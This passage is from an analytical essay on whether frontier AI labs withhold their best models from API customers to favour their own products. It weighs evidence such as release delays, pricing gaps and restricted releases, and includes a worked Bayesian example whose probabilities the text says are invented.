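There is already evidence on some of these signs. 吕 reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in August that Anthropic had finished training a model called Metis in February and still hadn't formally released it. On price, Willison found that his coding in Claude Code and Codex over 30 days would have cost $2,180 through the API. He had paid $200 for the two subscriptions.

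| Sign | Latest reading | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from internal use to sale | Over 3 months, unreleased (Anthropic's August model) | December 2026 | 机器之心 |
| | About 6 months, unreleased (Metis) | August 2026 | 吕 |
| Models in labs' own products | ChatGPT and Harvey use the same legal version of GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Price of equal use, individuals | $200 by subscription, $2,180 by API | May 2026 | Willison |
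| Price of equal use, large companies | API rates either way, before discounts | May 2026 | Willison |
| Anthropic's revenue from subscriptions | 22% | Third quarter 2026 | Sacra, Kahn |
| Anthropic's revenue from all its own products | Not published; at least about 21% | First nine months of 2026 | Sacra |
| Standard terms on competing uses | All three leading labs can cut off competitors | March 2026 | Brookings |
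| Negotiated supply terms | Mostly private; Cursor got 76 days' notice | August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Labs trading their own money | No public record | December 2026 | |
| Labs' drugs in human trials | None announced by Isomorphic or Anthropic | November 2026 | Company statements |
| Market share in coding tools | Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot roughly equal | March 2026 | Brookings |
| Survival of application companies | Harvey independent and growing | September 2026 | Ambrogi |
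| | Cursor sold to SpaceX | August 2026 | Advisor Perspectives |

The two most useful pieces of evidence are hard to get. A breakdown of a lab's revenue between its own products and sales to competitors would show whether it could afford to cut those competitors off. Negotiated contracts would show whether large customers are winning equal access. Anthropic doesn't publish this breakdown, and contracts usually become public only when the parties fall out, as OpenAI and Cursor did.

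Labs have always waited a long time between training a model and selling it, so a long wait alone is weak evidence of hoarding. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, when it had barely started selling products of its own. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since revised) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that staff probably used before customers could. A six-month wait is therefore within the normal range, but it would be new for a lab to make competitors wait for a model that its own products already use.

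Outsiders may not be able to tell which model a lab is holding back. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to train a large model, keep it, and distil it into cheaper ones for sale. Customers would then get a new model on time but would not know when the larger one was finished, so they could not measure how long it had been held back.

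The subscription gap can also be misleading. Willison's ratio of almost 11 to 1 overstates the typical discount because he calls himself a moderately heavy user, and the average subscriber uses less. The ratio would also halve if API prices halved, even if the labs left their subscriptions unchanged. For large companies, the discount may be shrinking. Managers at three software firms said that Anthropic ends a customer's negotiated discount once the customer reaches the usage limit in its contract (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch*). That would reduce the margins of a company that resells Claude if its own customers suddenly used more than it had planned for.

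The hardest sign to read is whether labs' products depend on private models, because a lab can build a product with an unreleased model and then run it on one anyone can buy. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that his team had brought some plans forward by about six months. Sottiaux was promoting Astra, so he had reason to exaggerate. But if he was even half right, OpenAI gained about three months on Cursor without running Codex on any model Cursor couldn't get. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was also using more than $600 of computing a day at API prices, which few application companies would pay for every employee. Outsiders could look for this kind of head start in launch timing. If a lab's major new features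 keep arriving within a few weeks of each new model, staff probably used the model to build them before its release.

Start-up survival rates are hard to interpret because most start-ups fail anyway. A better test would compare legal AI companies, whose market Anthropic has entered, with similar companies in markets that no lab has entered. The Android studies compared threatened and unthreatened apps in much the same way. If legal AI start-ups close or sell themselves more often than the others, the labs are a plausible cause.

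### Safety or profit?

A restricted release is consistent with both motives. The US government asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers it had approved, so that restriction is almost no evidence of what OpenAI wanted. Most cases have no such simple explanation, and the evidence to check is what the restriction covers, when it ends and whether the lab follows it too.

*Does it cover only dangerous tasks?* Ordinary customers, who get Fable instead of Mythos 5, mainly lose help with hacking and biology, as we would expect if the motive were safety. Anthropic's limit on building frontier models is more ambiguous because it mostly stops competitors. A limit on spreadsheets or contract review would be very hard to explain as a safety measure.

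*Does the restriction end once safeguards improve?* OpenAI described its June restriction as temporary and expected wider access within weeks, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Cursor had the GPT-5.6 models by late August, so that restriction did end. Anthropic's November pause on releases is still in place. If a company says its misuse filters work but still hasn't released the models, that would be a reason to suspect a motive other than safety.

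*Does the lab sell products built on the restricted model?* This is the most informative evidence. 龙玥, relaying The Information in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, points out that the labs don't have to weaken a model for their own applications as they do for outsiders. If a lab withheld a model from Cursor as too dangerous but sold a public coding agent built on it, the lab would have trouble justifying the restriction on safety grounds.

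A lab might have a decent explanation for using a restricted model in its own legal product while withholding it from competitors. A product that only accepts contracts and only returns marked-up contracts gives a hacker much less to work with than an API that answers anything. So a further check is whether the lab would let competitors such as Harvey use the model within the same limits and under the same monitoring. A lab that refused would be protecting its own product, whatever reason it gave.

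A lab's revenue can also help show whether it is withholding a model out of caution or for profit. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison quoted in June, argues that labs recover a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. If he is right, a lab that withholds a model and sells nothing in its place is losing money, but a jump in its product revenue while the model stays off the API would weaken the case that it is acting out of caution. Profit would be an even less likely explanation if a lab stopped training stronger models altogether. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating that option, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*.

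Better disclosure would settle some of this. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026) want labs to report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who decides. Reports on staff use could show whether a lab's product teams get a model that customers can't. Labs might send some of this information privately to regulators under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so officials could know months before customers such as Harvey.

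### How far should one sign move a reader?

A reader can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each outcome when new evidence appears. They start with a probability for each outcome, multiply it by their estimate of how likely the evidence would be if that outcome were coming, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose we want to predict which outcome will best describe the market for coding tools at the end of 2029. The sign we look for is a leading lab running its own coding product on a new model for six months during 2027 without selling that model to outsiders. All the probabilities below are invented.

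| Outcome | Before | Chance of the sign if this outcome is coming | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Rival-product | 60% | 10% | 6.0% | 26% |
| Reserved-model | 25% | 60% | 15.0% | 66% |
| Operator | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | | 22.7% | 100% |

The reserved-model outcome rises from 25% to 66%, because the sign is six times as likely under it as under the rival-product outcome. That is a big change for one observation, and it depends on the 10% chance assigned to seeing the sign under the rival-product outcome. Someone who thinks labs would often do this for safety reasons might put that chance at 30%, and should then end up at only 43%. People who disagree about how cautious labs are can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same event. The checks on motive matter because they help to estimate that chance.

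An ordinary restricted release, in which the lab supplies a model only to approved partners for two months, should change a reader's estimates much less. Suppose the chance of seeing such a release under the four outcomes, from supplier to operator, is 40%, 50%, 70% and 60%. The probability of the reserved-model outcome then rises from 25% to only 32%. Most of the alarm over restricted releases in 2026 was about releases of this kind.

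If 2027 passes without the stronger sign, that is also evidence, and the same table gives the reserved-model outcome 13% and the rival-product outcome 70%. Once a lab has withheld a model, the model's absence from Amazon's catalogue adds almost no further evidence, because both signs reflect the same event.

### Forecasts on record

Nathan Lambert made the boldest forecast in a June post in Interconnects, predicting that the labs' API businesses will decay over five to ten years. A fair test would therefore come between 2031 and 2036. Readers can check sooner whether labs release their best models in their own products before the API, as he also predicts. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion over the same period. Anthropic was already seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion in September, but a high valuation fits almost any of the four outcomes. The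 API business shows no decay yet. Anthropic collected slightly more in usage fees in the third quarter than in the whole first half, though some of that came from Claude Code.

Narayanan and Kapur forecast that the frontier will stay competitive, that the chip shortage will ease and that labs will move into products. The first forecast looks right so far. Meta joined the leading labs in October with its Muse Wonder model, then gave away a different model three days later (Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI - Edition 15*). One lab staying a year ahead of the others would refute that forecast. Narayanan and Kapur also doubt that labs will soon charge for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint resolved, because labs can't yet measure their customers' results well enough. If such pricing became common by 2028, labs would have moved further into their customers' businesses than Narayanan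 and Kapur expect.

In both forecasts, labs earn more from products, so growth in Claude Code or ChatGPT wouldn't show which is right. The forecasts differ over the API. Narayanan and Kapur call Lambert's prediction sharper than theirs, and under their argument, API sales could keep growing at thin margins. If competitors still get the best models on launch day in 2029 and API volumes are still rising, Lambert's forecast will look doubtful.

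In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 researchers gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models good enough to do AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected a public release. Within days of putting Astra on general sale, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can handle research tasks lasting a few days. That is evidence against the first group's forecast, unless they meant models much stronger than an intern.

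Around June, Doubleword's half-joking *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag of open-weight models and predicted that it would reach zero on that date. On December 3, Raschka's count still had the best open model 93 days behind. SemiAnalysis has a more careful forecast, in which the time open models take to catch up halves with each generation. The lag would never reach zero, but if a four-month lead shrank to two months, a lab would have very little time to profit from a model it kept to itself.

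Isomorphic expects to start human trials by the end of 2026, which is the next forecast to fall due. Another postponement would be mild evidence against the operator outcome in drugs, because a company with billions of dollars and one of the best design models would still not have started its first trial.
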